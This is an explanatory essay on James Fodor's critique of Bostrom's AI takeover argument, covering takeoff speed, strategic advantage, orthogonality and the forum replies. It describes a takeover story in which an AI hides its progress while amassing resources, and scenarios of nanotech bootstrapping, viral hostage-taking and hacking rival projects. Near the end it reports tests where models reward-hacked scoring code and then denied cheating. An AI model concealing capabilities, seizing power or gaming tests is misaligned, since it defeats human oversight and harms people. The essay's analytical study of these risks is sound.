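# James Fodor's "Critique of Superintelligence" and the debate over Nick Bostrom's AI takeover argument

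## Bostrom's 2014 argument and Fodor's objection to its use of "intelligence"

*Critique of Superintelligence* is a series of five essays in which James Fodor disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential argument that artificial intelligence could take over the world. Bostrom set out the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he wrote while directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Fodor posted the essays on 13 December 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. People in that movement often argued for AI safety research on grounds close to Bostrom's, and Fodor thought those grounds were weak.

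### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. He does not claim that such a machine is close, and most of the book concerns what happens after somebody builds a machine about as capable as a person. His worry starts from an analogy with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans gained that power through fairly minor differences in the brain, so a machine with a much bigger advantage might gain similar power over humans.

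How quickly could the advantage open up? Bostrom calls the passage from human level to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a system matches one ordinary adult with access to the usual information and tools, and it ends when the system is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. Somewhere in between lies the "crossover", the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

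- **Fast:** minutes, hours or days.
- **Moderate:** months or years.
- **Slow:** decades or centuries.

The boundaries between Bostrom's takeoff categories are slightly imprecise, since fourteen pages later he also counts a takeoff lasting weeks as fast. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow takeoff.

His reasoning runs through one equation:

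*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system smarter. Programmers and the system itself can both supply it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so a system with high recalcitrance gains little from a given effort. Recalcitrance tends to rise as engineers use up the easy improvements and to fall when one improvement makes the next one easier.

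On pages 75 and 76 Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*. All the optimisation power comes from the AI, which uses all its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, so he sets optimisation power equal to intelligence, *I*. This gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, with the solution *I* = *Ae*^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level of intelligence. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest.

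Exponential growth can still be slow. The doubling time in this model is about 0.69 times *k*, and the equation doesn't determine whether *k* is a minute or a century. Bostrom thinks doublings could take seconds in some scenarios, if the gains come from better algorithms or from hardware and data that already exist. That is an empirical claim that needs separate support.

In the second case, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Outside effort alone doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software improvements combined. Once the AI contributes as much as everyone else, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The formula gives infinite capacity at 18 months, but Bostrom notes that the model would have stopped applying by then because of physical limits. Even this growth counts as a moderate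 takeoff under his own categories.

The speed of the takeoff matters because it affects whether one project gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If the takeoff is fast, he argues, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one begins. If it is slow, several projects will probably go through it side by side, with none far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could go either way. In his example, the leading project is six months ahead, and a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. A single machine could therefore come to dominate even if the takeoff took longer than hours or days.

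Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" the machine could use to exploit its lead: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In his illustrative takeover story, an AI improves itself, hides its progress while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

### Fodor's seven premises

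Bostrom never sets all this out as a numbered argument, and Fodor complains that the book is often vague about what the reader should conclude. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, therefore builds his own version:

1. A superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future, meaning decades to centuries.
2. If one arrives, some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.
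3. That agent would probably capture all or most of the "cosmic endowment", the space and resources in the part of the universe that anyone could reach from Earth.
4. It would probably put them to uses at odds with human values.

From these four he draws a preliminary conclusion, the "AI Doom Scenario", in which all of this likely happens. Three further premises lead from there to a recommendation:

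5. Work on AI safety has a non-trivial chance of noticeably lowering the probability of the AI Doom Scenario.
6. If it has that chance, its expected value is exceptionally high.
7. Morally, the effective altruism community does best to direct a large share of its spare money and talent to whichever cause has the highest expected value.

The main conclusion, which Fodor calls the "AI Safety Thesis", is that the community should put a large fraction of its resources into AI safety.

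Fodor traces the first four premises to chapters 1 to 9 of the book and parts of the fifth to chapters 13 and 14. He acknowledges that the sixth and seventh are barely in the book. He took them from discussion among effective altruists because they connect the abstract argument to what people do with their money. He also accepts that Bostrom might word the premises differently. The second, at least, is close to the text, where Bostrom writes that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence "would probably have a decisive strategic advantage".

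Fodor broadly accepts the first premise of Bostrom's argument but disputes the rest. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, he agrees that superhuman AI will probably be developed, even if it takes a century, though he puts little weight on the expert surveys that Bostrom cites.

Fodor's critique drew few votes and comments on the EA Forum. Part 1 has 22 points, the forum's tally of readers' votes, and the other four parts have 10, 3, 4 and 12. The forum's page *Superintelligence (book)* lists 13 comments under Part 1, several of them Fodor's own replies, and two under Part 5. The first commenter gave a "weak upvote", asked for more headings and thought that fewer than five posts would have been enough. The longest response came from the AISafety.com reading group. Søren Elverlin wrote in the thread that the group had spent two sessions on the critique, for which he had prepared a paragraph-by-paragraph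 answer, and he linked to the recordings.

### Three meanings of one word

The biggest problem with the book, according to Fodor, is that Bostrom hardly discusses what intelligence is and slides between three conceptions of it. Fodor numbers them and gives page references:

- **Intelligence(1):** the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform (page 22).
- **Intelligence(2):** a measurable quantity along a single dimension, a sort of general mental effectiveness (pages 70 and 76).
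- **Intelligence(3):** skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, that is, working out which steps lead to a given goal (page 107).

Fodor thinks these three meanings of "intelligence" are distinct. The first covers a wide range of skills. Some help each other, some have little to do with each other, and some interfere with each other. The second resembles IQ. The third is only one of many human abilities, and IQ tests mostly measure something else.

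Fodor's charge of equivocation has the most force against the argument about self-improvement. As Fodor reads him, Bostrom reasons that building AI is a cognitive task, so a machine better than humans at cognitive tasks will be better at building AI, and will therefore improve itself, then improve itself faster. The first step uses Intelligence(1), but the last step, where growth is proportional to the current level, uses Intelligence(2), because the differential equation on pages 75 and 76 requires a single quantity.

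Fodor presents a dilemma. If intelligence is a bundle of distinct abilities, there may be no general way to raise it. Designing AIs might require many separate skills, each of which needs its own kind of improvement and all of which have to stay in balance. If intelligence is instead a single number, self-reinforcing growth makes sense mathematically, but a machine might score highly, on IQ tests for example, and still be no good at designing AIs.

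Fodor makes a similar complaint about the superpowers. A machine that is good only at prediction and means-ends reasoning would not necessarily be able to do scientific research, use natural language competently or manipulate people. Those abilities follow only if the machine already has Intelligence(1). Yet Fodor argues that Bostrom needs the narrow Intelligence(3) to claim that a superintelligence could keep an absurd goal such as filling the universe with paperclips.

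Fodor sums up his judgements in a table:

| Sense of the word | Quick takeoff | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence(1) | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Intelligence(2) | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intelligence(3) | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

No row makes every outcome likely, and he calls this fatal to the argument. He admits that the entries are vague and subjective.

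The table does less damage to Bostrom's argument than it appears to. The three senses are less opposed than the separate rows imply. By Fodor's own account, planning and means-ends reasoning are among the human cognitive abilities, so any machine with Intelligence(1) also has Intelligence(3). Bostrom can use the sense in the first row throughout, and his definition of superintelligence on page 22 already commits him to it. The superpowers then follow with little further argument. That leaves him to defend his claims about quick takeoff and the machine's goals. The table calls a quick takeoff highly unlikely, but Fodor's argument up to this point supports only the weaker claim that a bundle of abilities gives "no reason to think" that intelligence would feed on itself.

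The pages Fodor cites also support his reading less well than one would hope. He cites a drawing on page 70, which places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on one line, as evidence that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number. But in a note to that drawing, Bostrom says he used a single dimension for simplicity and that a profile of many abilities would serve the point equally well. Bostrom brings up IQ on page 93 mainly to dismiss it, writing that if somebody showed that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. In a note to the growth equation, he says the ability that matters most for the equation is the AI's skill at the design work of improving itself.

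That last note gives Bostrom a way out of the dilemma. If *I* means skill at designing AI, the equation can have one variable without assuming that all of intelligence is one variable. Bostrom writes that a system with enough skill at intelligence amplification can then develop whatever other skills it needs, including empathy and political judgement. He explains how it would gain the superpowers in the same way, whereas Fodor assumes in his objection that it would start from means-ends reasoning alone.

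With this repair, the equation describes only how design skill grows, so Bostrom needs a further argument that design skill converts quickly into persuasion, hacking and the other skills. He does little beyond asserting that it does. He also doesn't say how to measure design skill, and he concedes on page 65 that the equation is "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. Fodor was right that the mathematics looks more rigorous than it is, and he could have cited this concession as support.

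### What the commenters answered

Two commenters, whom Fodor calls Flodorner and Lukas, replied directly to the dilemma. One of them pointed out that several abilities can reinforce one another, as they arguably did in human evolution. If each ability grows in proportion to the others, they can all grow ever faster, just as a single quantity can. The commenter's condition for this was that all the eigenvalues be positive. An eigenvalue here is the growth rate of a particular mix of abilities that rises or falls together, so a positive eigenvalue means that the mix grows.

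The other reply needed no mathematics. If an AI is better than humans at every cognitive task, then for any ability X, it is also better at improving X, at improving its ability to improve X, and so on. It can therefore build an AI better than itself.

A third commenter called the single quantity "a red herring" because an AI could make progress on several variables at once. The commenter also suggested that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability, and gave the example of Tim Ferriss, the self-help author, who has applied a handful of rules about learning to languages, investing and writing. Another forum member suspected survivorship bias, because plenty of people follow such rules and we hear from the ones who got rich.

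Fodor replied to the point about mutual reinforcement that it was possible, but that Bostrom had not argued for it, and that abilities could just as well inhibit each other's growth. With dozens of abilities, he said, the interactions become very complicated, which makes the simple idea that growth is proportional to intelligence much less convincing. He answered the second reply by saying that skill at improving X may have no clear relation to the level of X. For example, designing a better chess program might have nothing to do with playing chess well. He conceded that a superhuman AI would beat humans at designing AIs. He told the third commenter that neither human intelligence nor the history of AI research seems to be explained by a few general factors, and that in any case the burden was on Bostrom to show that such factors exist.

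Fodor's point about the burden of proof is fair, but his chess example gives his argument less support than he wants. If playing chess well does not help anyone build chess programs, then chess is outside the feedback loop, and the loop can work without it. The loop depends on whether skill at designing AI helps produce more of that skill, and Fodor's concession grants much of this.

On the other side, even if an AI that is better at everything can build its own superior, an explosion also depends on how much each machine improves on the last. If the first machine builds a successor 1% better than itself, that successor builds one 0.5% better, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine surpasses its maker, but none is ever more than about 2% better than the first.

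### Two abilities that improve each other

A small calculation helps to separate what the two sides got right. Take two abilities that both start at 1, and let each grow at a rate equal to the current level of the other. They stay equal and follow the curve *e*^*t*, so after three units of time both stand at about 20. Nothing in this setup is a single quantity called intelligence, and neither ability acts on itself, yet growth runs away. (The eigenvalues of this pair are +1 and −1, so the commenter asked for more than was necessary. One positive eigenvalue is enough here.)

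If each ability instead grows at a rate equal to the square root of the other's level, both follow (1 + *t*/2)², which comes to 6.25 after three units of time. The abilities still help each other, but with diminishing returns, so growth falls from 100% per unit of time at the start to 40% by the end. If the rate is instead the other's level raised to the power 1.1, returns increase slightly, and both abilities reach about 35 after three units and infinity after ten.

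In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes how a quantity grows when its growth rate is proportional to its own level raised to some power. If the power is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, and a power of one half gives a quadratic curve. A power of 1 gives exponential growth. With a power above 1, the quantity reaches infinity in finite time, which Ord takes as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then. The two abilities in the example follow the same equation because they start at the same level and affect each other in the same way. Their growth therefore depends on the returns to improvement, not on whether intelligence is split into two abilities.

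Fodor's division of intelligence into many abilities matters more when one of them cannot improve. A third ability, such as the judgement to pick experiments worth running, might stay at 1 throughout. If the other two can grow only as fast as their weakest input allows, each gains one unit per unit of time and they reach 4. With a milder bottleneck, each grows at the geometric mean of its improving partner's level and the fixed ability's level. Since the fixed level is 1, that rate is the square root of the partner's level, and the answer is 6.25 again because a mild bottleneck is equivalent to diminishing returns in this example.

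Inhibition can even stop growth. If the first ability grows at a rate equal to the second's level, while the second shrinks at a rate equal to the first's level, the first peaks at about 1.4 in less than one unit of time, when the second reaches zero. So Fodor is right that interactions between abilities could stop an explosion, but neither he nor Bostrom gives evidence on whether the abilities involved in designing AI interact in this way.

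Later modellers have mostly avoided the question of what the variable measures. Ord describes recent work, based on economic theories of growth, in which the growing quantity is an AI's computational efficiency, meaning how much research labour it delivers from a given amount of computing. Researchers can measure this efficiency and put it into a differential equation without a theory of the mind. But Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and that no one has yet modelled an intelligence explosion.

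## Part 2 of the critique: fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Fodor turns next to Bostrom's claim that one machine would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the claim depends mainly on a takeoff that lasts days or hours, which would leave nobody time to respond. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* he goes through five of Bostrom's arguments for such a takeoff and calls them "fundamentally circular", because he thinks each scenario is plausible or relevant only if one already assumes that the takeoff, or some key part of it, is fast. He then gives five arguments of his own for a slower takeoff.

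Calling an argument circular is a stronger charge than calling it unsupported, because an unsupported premise might still turn out to be right, while no evidence can repair an argument that assumes its conclusion.

### Bostrom's five arguments

The charge of circularity fits best where Bostrom imagines an AI with two subsystems, one made of specialised techniques and the other capable of general reasoning. The AI's answers come from whichever subsystem does better, so progress in general reasoning doesn't affect them until it overtakes the specialised techniques. Suppose the specialised subsystem scores 50 throughout, while the general one starts at 10 and gains 10 a month. The whole system scores 50 for four months and then starts to climb by 10 a month. This would surprise people who had watched only the overall score, but the general subsystem had been improving at that rate all along.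 Fodor says that Bostrom has only redescribed a fast takeoff in more detail, and he is right, since the speed of the climb depends on how fast Bostrom assumes the general subsystem improves. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the forum LessWrong, similarly said that the scenario explains how people might mistake easy progress for hard progress, but not why progress would be easy.

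Bostrom takes another argument from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence from mouse to Einstein, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, so an AI that had advanced slowly along the scale for years might pass both within a month or so. Fodor replies that we can't infer from a short distance how long it will take to cross. One commenter thought this went too far, because any meaningful measure of distance in intelligence should correlate at least somewhat with the time needed to cross it.

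The commenter has a point, but it doesn't support Bostrom's argument as much as he needs. Suppose AI takes 30 years to get from mouse to village idiot, and the gap from there to Einstein is a hundredth as wide. At a constant speed, AI would cross that gap in about 110 days. For AI to cross it in one day, the gap would have to be about 11,000 times narrower than the distance from mouse to village idiot. Bostrom's takeoff also continues well past Einstein, to a level far above all of humanity combined. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect a takeoff lasting months, but very little reason to expect one lasting hours. It isn't circular, but Bostrom hasn't said how fast AI would progress.

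The "content overhang" is a store of knowledge that a new machine could absorb quickly. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a program that processed 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks, it would master the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent. Fodor answers that reading time hardly matters, because the slow part is improving an AI from one version to the next. He adds that nobody knows how to build such a reader.

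That answer misses Bostrom's point. He separates the time a machine takes to reach human level from the time it takes to go beyond it, and his claim is only about the second. He derives his estimate of a few weeks from the machine's reading speed, so his argument isn't circular here either. A LessWrong reader found the real weakness by asking why a machine that reads so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before it reached human level. This happened with large language models, which developers trained on much of the public web long before anyone called them human-level. A commenter under Fodor's essay added that an agent may learn less from data about a world that doesn't include it than from the results of its own actions.

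Bostrom's "hardware overhang" argument is similar. If the first human-level program runs on a PC, he says, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. Fodor objects that Bostrom assumes researchers would pass up an available improvement. He thinks researchers with a promising system would already be running it on nearly the best hardware they could get. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives almost the same reply in its 2018 page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Bostrom acknowledges that the first human-level program might need expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply.

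Fodor's reply doesn't answer one version of the hardware argument. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a project that had used every available chip for training could then run a huge number of copies on the same chips. AI Impacts answers that the copies would only replace copies of a slightly worse system, which is a good answer if such a system exists.

Bostrom's last argument is that if one key insight has long eluded programmers, the AI might leap from below human level to far above it once somebody finds that insight. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a version by the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg that combines this argument with the previous one. They argue that if hardware is already plentiful, a new algorithm can have its full effect immediately.

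Fodor calls it "grossly implausible" that a single insight would be enough, given how complex human intelligence is and how steadily AI has advanced over 60 years. One commenter had the impression that progress had been rather jumpy. The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Fodor, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that research on innovation finds mostly small improvements, with occasional bigger ones. Bostrom's conditional may well be true, but he gives no reason to think that AI is one insight short, so "unsupported" is again fairer than "implausible".

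So the charge of circularity applies to one of the five arguments. Fodor also makes a better complaint, that Bostrom describes things that could happen without giving any reason to think them probable. Bostrom summarizes the algorithmic arguments by saying only that there are "at least some possible circumstances" in which improvement would be easy. Yet he opens the chapter by saying that a takeoff, if it occurs, "will likely be explosive".

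Fodor's list also omits the argument that Bostrom needs most. Bostrom says explicitly that takeoff can be fast even if improvement isn't easy, as long as the effort going into it grows quickly enough, first from people and then from the machine. Part 1 of Fodor's critique addressed self-improvement, but only by attacking the word "intelligence". A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* addressed it more directly, arguing that the overhangs could happen only once and had probably been used up already, so a fast takeoff depended on the growth in effort. For one project to take over the world, its effort would have to rival everybody else's, and Bostrom doesn't say how large he expects it to get.

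### Evidence on sudden jumps

One commenter gave Fodor better evidence than his own by quoting the AI Impacts page and "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes first. His best counterexample is nuclear weapons, where the jump had specific physical causes, such as the gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear reactions.

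AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. In 2007, for example, computer chess made a little over five years' progress in one step. At first, jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare, and the researchers had verified only around five. But AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* later listed 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, though only ten events produced a large jump that the researchers considered robust. They had mostly looked at technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the count doesn't show how often an ordinary technology has one.

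Neither source gives much reason to expect decades of warning. Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which most people would call very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

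Another commenter warned that historical parallels depend heavily on what one compares AI with. Few scientific projects have gone from poor to superhuman in days, but several narrow AI systems had recently passed human level quite quickly. Christiano had already agreed that a system often goes from "really lame" to "really awesome" over days of training, but said it is better to compare it with the system the same people could have trained six months earlier. That is the right comparison for judging whether one project can surprise the world, which can't be judged from a single training run.

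Yudkowsky later raised a harder objection in a debate with Christiano about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly weaker predecessor but denied that the predecessor would have a slightly weaker effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a power source. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas engineers will be trying to make every AI useful. If he is right, companies will put weaker systems to work early and the world will see the change coming. Neither of them could point to a case close enough to AI to settle the disagreement.

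### Why building a superintelligence might be slow

Three of Fodor's own arguments concern how an AI would become superintelligent. The first is that research projects do not produce advances of this size in days. He says Bostrom can't appeal to the machine's superhuman abilities, because it doesn't have them yet. Fodor calls the idea of such a rapid advance "simply absurd" and then "patently absurd". Magnus Vinding, who largely agreed with him and had written a book making many of the same points, asked him to drop the word "absurd". Vinding wrote that "highly unlikely" would make the same point, and that sceptics already had enough trouble with people who assumed they just didn't understand.

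Fodor's argument starts the takeoff too early. He describes a jump from "clearly sub-human to obviously super-human", but Bostrom's takeoff begins at human level. From then on, the project has a digital researcher that it can copy and perhaps speed up, which no earlier project had. History is therefore a good guide to how long people will take to build that researcher, but less so to what happens afterwards.

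Vinding replies in *When Machines Improve Machines* that computers already perform calculations no human could, and that engineers depend on them to design new machines. Superhuman abilities have therefore contributed to machine design for decades, and growth has continued without an explosion. But people were still doing the rest of the work, and they may have set the pace of growth. If machines take over that work too, the pace could change.

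Fodor's second point is that an intelligent system will need many specialised parts, and that getting them to work together without bottlenecks will take a lot of trial and error. This is plausible and more specific than his complaint about the speed of science, but he doesn't give a timescale for it. Some of the trial and error would also take place on computers, where a faster researcher with more chips could finish it sooner.

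Fodor also argues that extra hardware may not help much, since many algorithms are hard to split across processors. For example, if 5% of a computation has to run in sequence, even unlimited processors can make it only 20 times faster. But a project can also use new hardware to run more copies of the same AI, each working on a different problem, which doesn't require splitting up the algorithm. The copies would still have to wait for one another's results, as human researchers do.

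Together, these arguments make a takeoff within hours or days look very unlikely. They are much weaker against a takeoff over months, because Fodor never estimates how long integration or redesigning algorithms would take.

### Experiments, factories and permits

Fodor's other two arguments are stronger. He says that they preclude a fast takeoff, but they mostly concern how long a superintelligent machine would need to become powerful after one.

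In Bostrom's examples, the machine nearly always wins with technology that humans don't have. Fodor says the machine would need experiments and prototypes to develop it. Faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions or biological processes, and computers can't simulate most such systems accurately enough to replace the laboratory. Fodor doesn't consider that a better scientist might need fewer experiments, though it would presumably still need some.

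The machine would also need computers, power stations, raw materials and factories, along with people to maintain them. If it operates within the law, it also needs staff, permits and lawyers. Fodor expects all this to take "many years or even decades". Advanced technology could shorten the time, but somebody would first have to build the factories that make the tools needed to produce it. The machine also could not ignore governments until it had the military strength to defy them, which would take time to acquire.

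Yudkowsky partly agreed about the delays. In the debate with Christiano, he remarked that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining time was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". But he drew the opposite conclusion, that slow institutions would keep weaker AIs from changing much until an AI arrived that could bypass those institutions. Of Fodor's obstacles, factories might still delay such an AI, but lawyers and permits would not.

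### The exchange with Denkenberger

The commenter Denkenberger quoted a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI would not need factories. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails a design to a laboratory and receives proteins by post. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple machine that builds a better one, and within days the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Fodor replied that the AI would receive only a little protein by post, and that world domination takes a lot of material. To make more, he argued, the AI would need laboratories, which take time to build and equip.

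Denkenberger answered that a tiny amount of machinery would be enough if it could copy itself. He said the machines could consume plants and animals and collect uranium from the sea. He thought the ideal doubling time was about 100 seconds, which would give the AI a million missiles in about two hours, though he said days was more reasonable.

The arithmetic of doubling supports his case even more than this suggests. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, or about 33 minutes. Two hours allow 72 doublings, enough to turn three trillionths of a gram, about the weight of one copy of the human genome, into about 14,000 tonnes. But this works only if every new machine finds as much material and energy as the first one did. Bacteria can double in about 20 minutes under ideal conditions, which would give a millionfold increase in under seven hours, but they can't sustain that rate because they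 run out of food. The disagreement is about the supply of material and energy, which a shorter doubling time would only exhaust sooner.

Another commenter estimated how much seawater would be needed to supply the uranium, which is plentiful in the sea but very dilute. The commenter calculated that each missile would require the uranium from about 18 cubic kilometres of seawater, so a million missiles would require more than the whole Mediterranean, which holds 3.75 million cubic kilometres. The estimate seems to be ten times too high, because the commenter's own inputs give about 1.8 cubic kilometres per missile. A million missiles would then need about 1.8 million cubic kilometres, or roughly half the Mediterranean.

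Even with the correction, the critic is clearly right on this point. To process that much water in two hours, the machines would have to handle 250 cubic kilometres a second, more than a million times the flow of the Amazon. The same critic doubted that new biological machines would survive among the microbes already living everywhere. Denkenberger thought good design could beat evolution there, but he conceded the point about uranium.

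Denkenberger then suggested that a superintelligence could instead hold the world hostage with engineered viruses, or with some more effective method that humans can't think of. This would take far less material, so Fodor's argument about infrastructure is weaker against it. But running the world takes more than doing terrible damage. A machine that killed the people who keep its power stations going would soon lose its power supply unless it had replacements ready, and making those would require factories. Denkenberger concluded that "we cannot dismiss" a very quick takeover. That may be true, but Bostrom's argument requires such a takeover to be likely.

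### If the takeoff lasts months or years

Fodor argues against a takeoff that lasts days, but in Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, a six-month lead is still enough to put one project in charge. If both projects advance at the same speed, the leader has the only superintelligence for those six months. If factories and experiments take as long as Fodor expects, the rival would finish its own machine long before the leader had built much. Leads have also often been short. In six Cold War technology races that Bostrom lists, the gap between the two superpowers ranged from one month to 60.

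The leader would therefore have to stop its rivals with something it could use almost immediately. Bostrom suggests that it would disable the competing projects, and hacking them might require no new factories. Fodor doesn't discuss this possibility. Success would give the machine more time, but it would still depend on human infrastructure and have to deal with governments.

A slower takeoff also weakens Fodor's case in one respect. He assumes that the machine has to build nearly everything it needs. But if AI spreads through the economy for several years first, as Christiano and Davidson expected, people will build the data centres and automated factories themselves, get the permits and connect the machines. An AI could then gain power by taking control of existing infrastructure. It would probably face rival AIs and a more alert public, but physical construction would no longer be the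 main obstacle. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* considers a takeover possible without a sudden step, but less likely than one that begins with such a step.

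## AI goals, the value of safety work and Fodor's 2020 risk estimate

A machine that could take over the world would be no threat if its goals suited us. Bostrom thinks its goals probably wouldn't suit us unless its designers were very careful or very lucky. In Part 3 of his critique, Fodor mostly argues against that claim.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on one island.

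He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

By intelligence, Bostrom essentially means skill at planning, the third of Fodor's three senses. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, because planning can serve any goal. Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might plan superbly without ever acquiring them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent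 planner.

All of this concerns which agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticizes a switch from that modest claim to one that makes hostile AI look likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover how easy it would be to build any particular combination of intelligence and goals. But he also writes that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. His argument depends on something like this claim about ease, which he supports much less fully than the claim about what is possible.

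*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of animals, but it is also true of wasps, so it doesn't follow that the values will be ones we like.

### Common sense

In Bostrom's best-known examples, a machine follows an instruction to a ridiculous extreme. A machine told to make paperclips sends out probes to harvest the energy of the universe, and one told to make people happy takes over their brains and stimulates the pleasure centres. Fodor objects that any human would see these as absurd readings of the instruction. He argues that if a superintelligence has every human cognitive ability, it has common sense and should see the absurdity too.

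Bostrom anticipated this, though Fodor doesn't mention that he did. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom's answer is that the machine knows what we meant, but its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point in the comments and explained how it could come about. Someone could write a program that knows all about common sense but chooses its actions by calculating which ones maximise some function. It could then use its knowledge of people to predict what they will do, without that knowledge influencing its goal. Shah thought that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, was an attempt to build such a program. By analogy, he said that if we found out somebody had created our world to produce organisms that reproduce as much as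 possible, we would understand what our sex drive was for but carry on using birth control.

Shah's reply defeats Fodor's inference. Understanding what somebody wants is different from wanting to give it to them, as any con artist could confirm.

However, the birth-control analogy helps Bostrom less than it first seems to. People have departed from what evolution "designed" them for, but they have a mix of sometimes conflicting desires rather than a single goal to maximise. The analogy makes it easy to imagine an AI whose goals differ from its designers' intentions, but it doesn't support the picture of a machine that pursues one goal indefinitely.

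Training a system with a function also doesn't guarantee that the system will maximise that function. Another researcher, Richard Ngo, pressed Shah on this in 2020. Developers give the function to the training algorithm, which keeps adjusting the AI until it scores well, but the finished AI may have a different goal. Shah worried that developers might choose the wrong function, and that the AI might learn the wrong goal even if they chose the right one.

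Fodor replied to Shah that people had used function-maximising methods for decades without getting anywhere near human-level AI. Shah pointed out that they had never had so much computing power. He also expected advanced AI to interpret instructions sensibly, but only because people would work to make it do so. They therefore disagreed less about the outcome than about whether common sense would produce it without that work.

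Later evidence favours Shah on this narrower question. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which AI models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, found that the models' answers showed awareness that users didn't want this, and that the models disavowed cheating when asked about it. Asking for good behaviour doesn't always help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from an institute that has long warned about AI takeover, describes a case where the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. Cheating on a test is far less extreme than turning the Earth into paperclips, but it shows that a system can recognise an intention and still act against it.

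### Would an AI keep its goals?

Fodor also doubts that a superintelligence would keep the goal it started with. People reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, for example when they change religion or move from one political extreme to another. A machine with the full range of human abilities could presumably do the same. He adds that Bostrom never explains whether an agent needs a final goal, or whether it could have several goals that support one another, none of them final.

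Fodor responds to the possible objection that he treats machines as though they were people by arguing that words like "goal" and "motivation" get their meaning from people and animals. He says that Bostrom shouldn't use these words if they mean something else for machines, and that human examples are fair evidence if they mean roughly the same thing.

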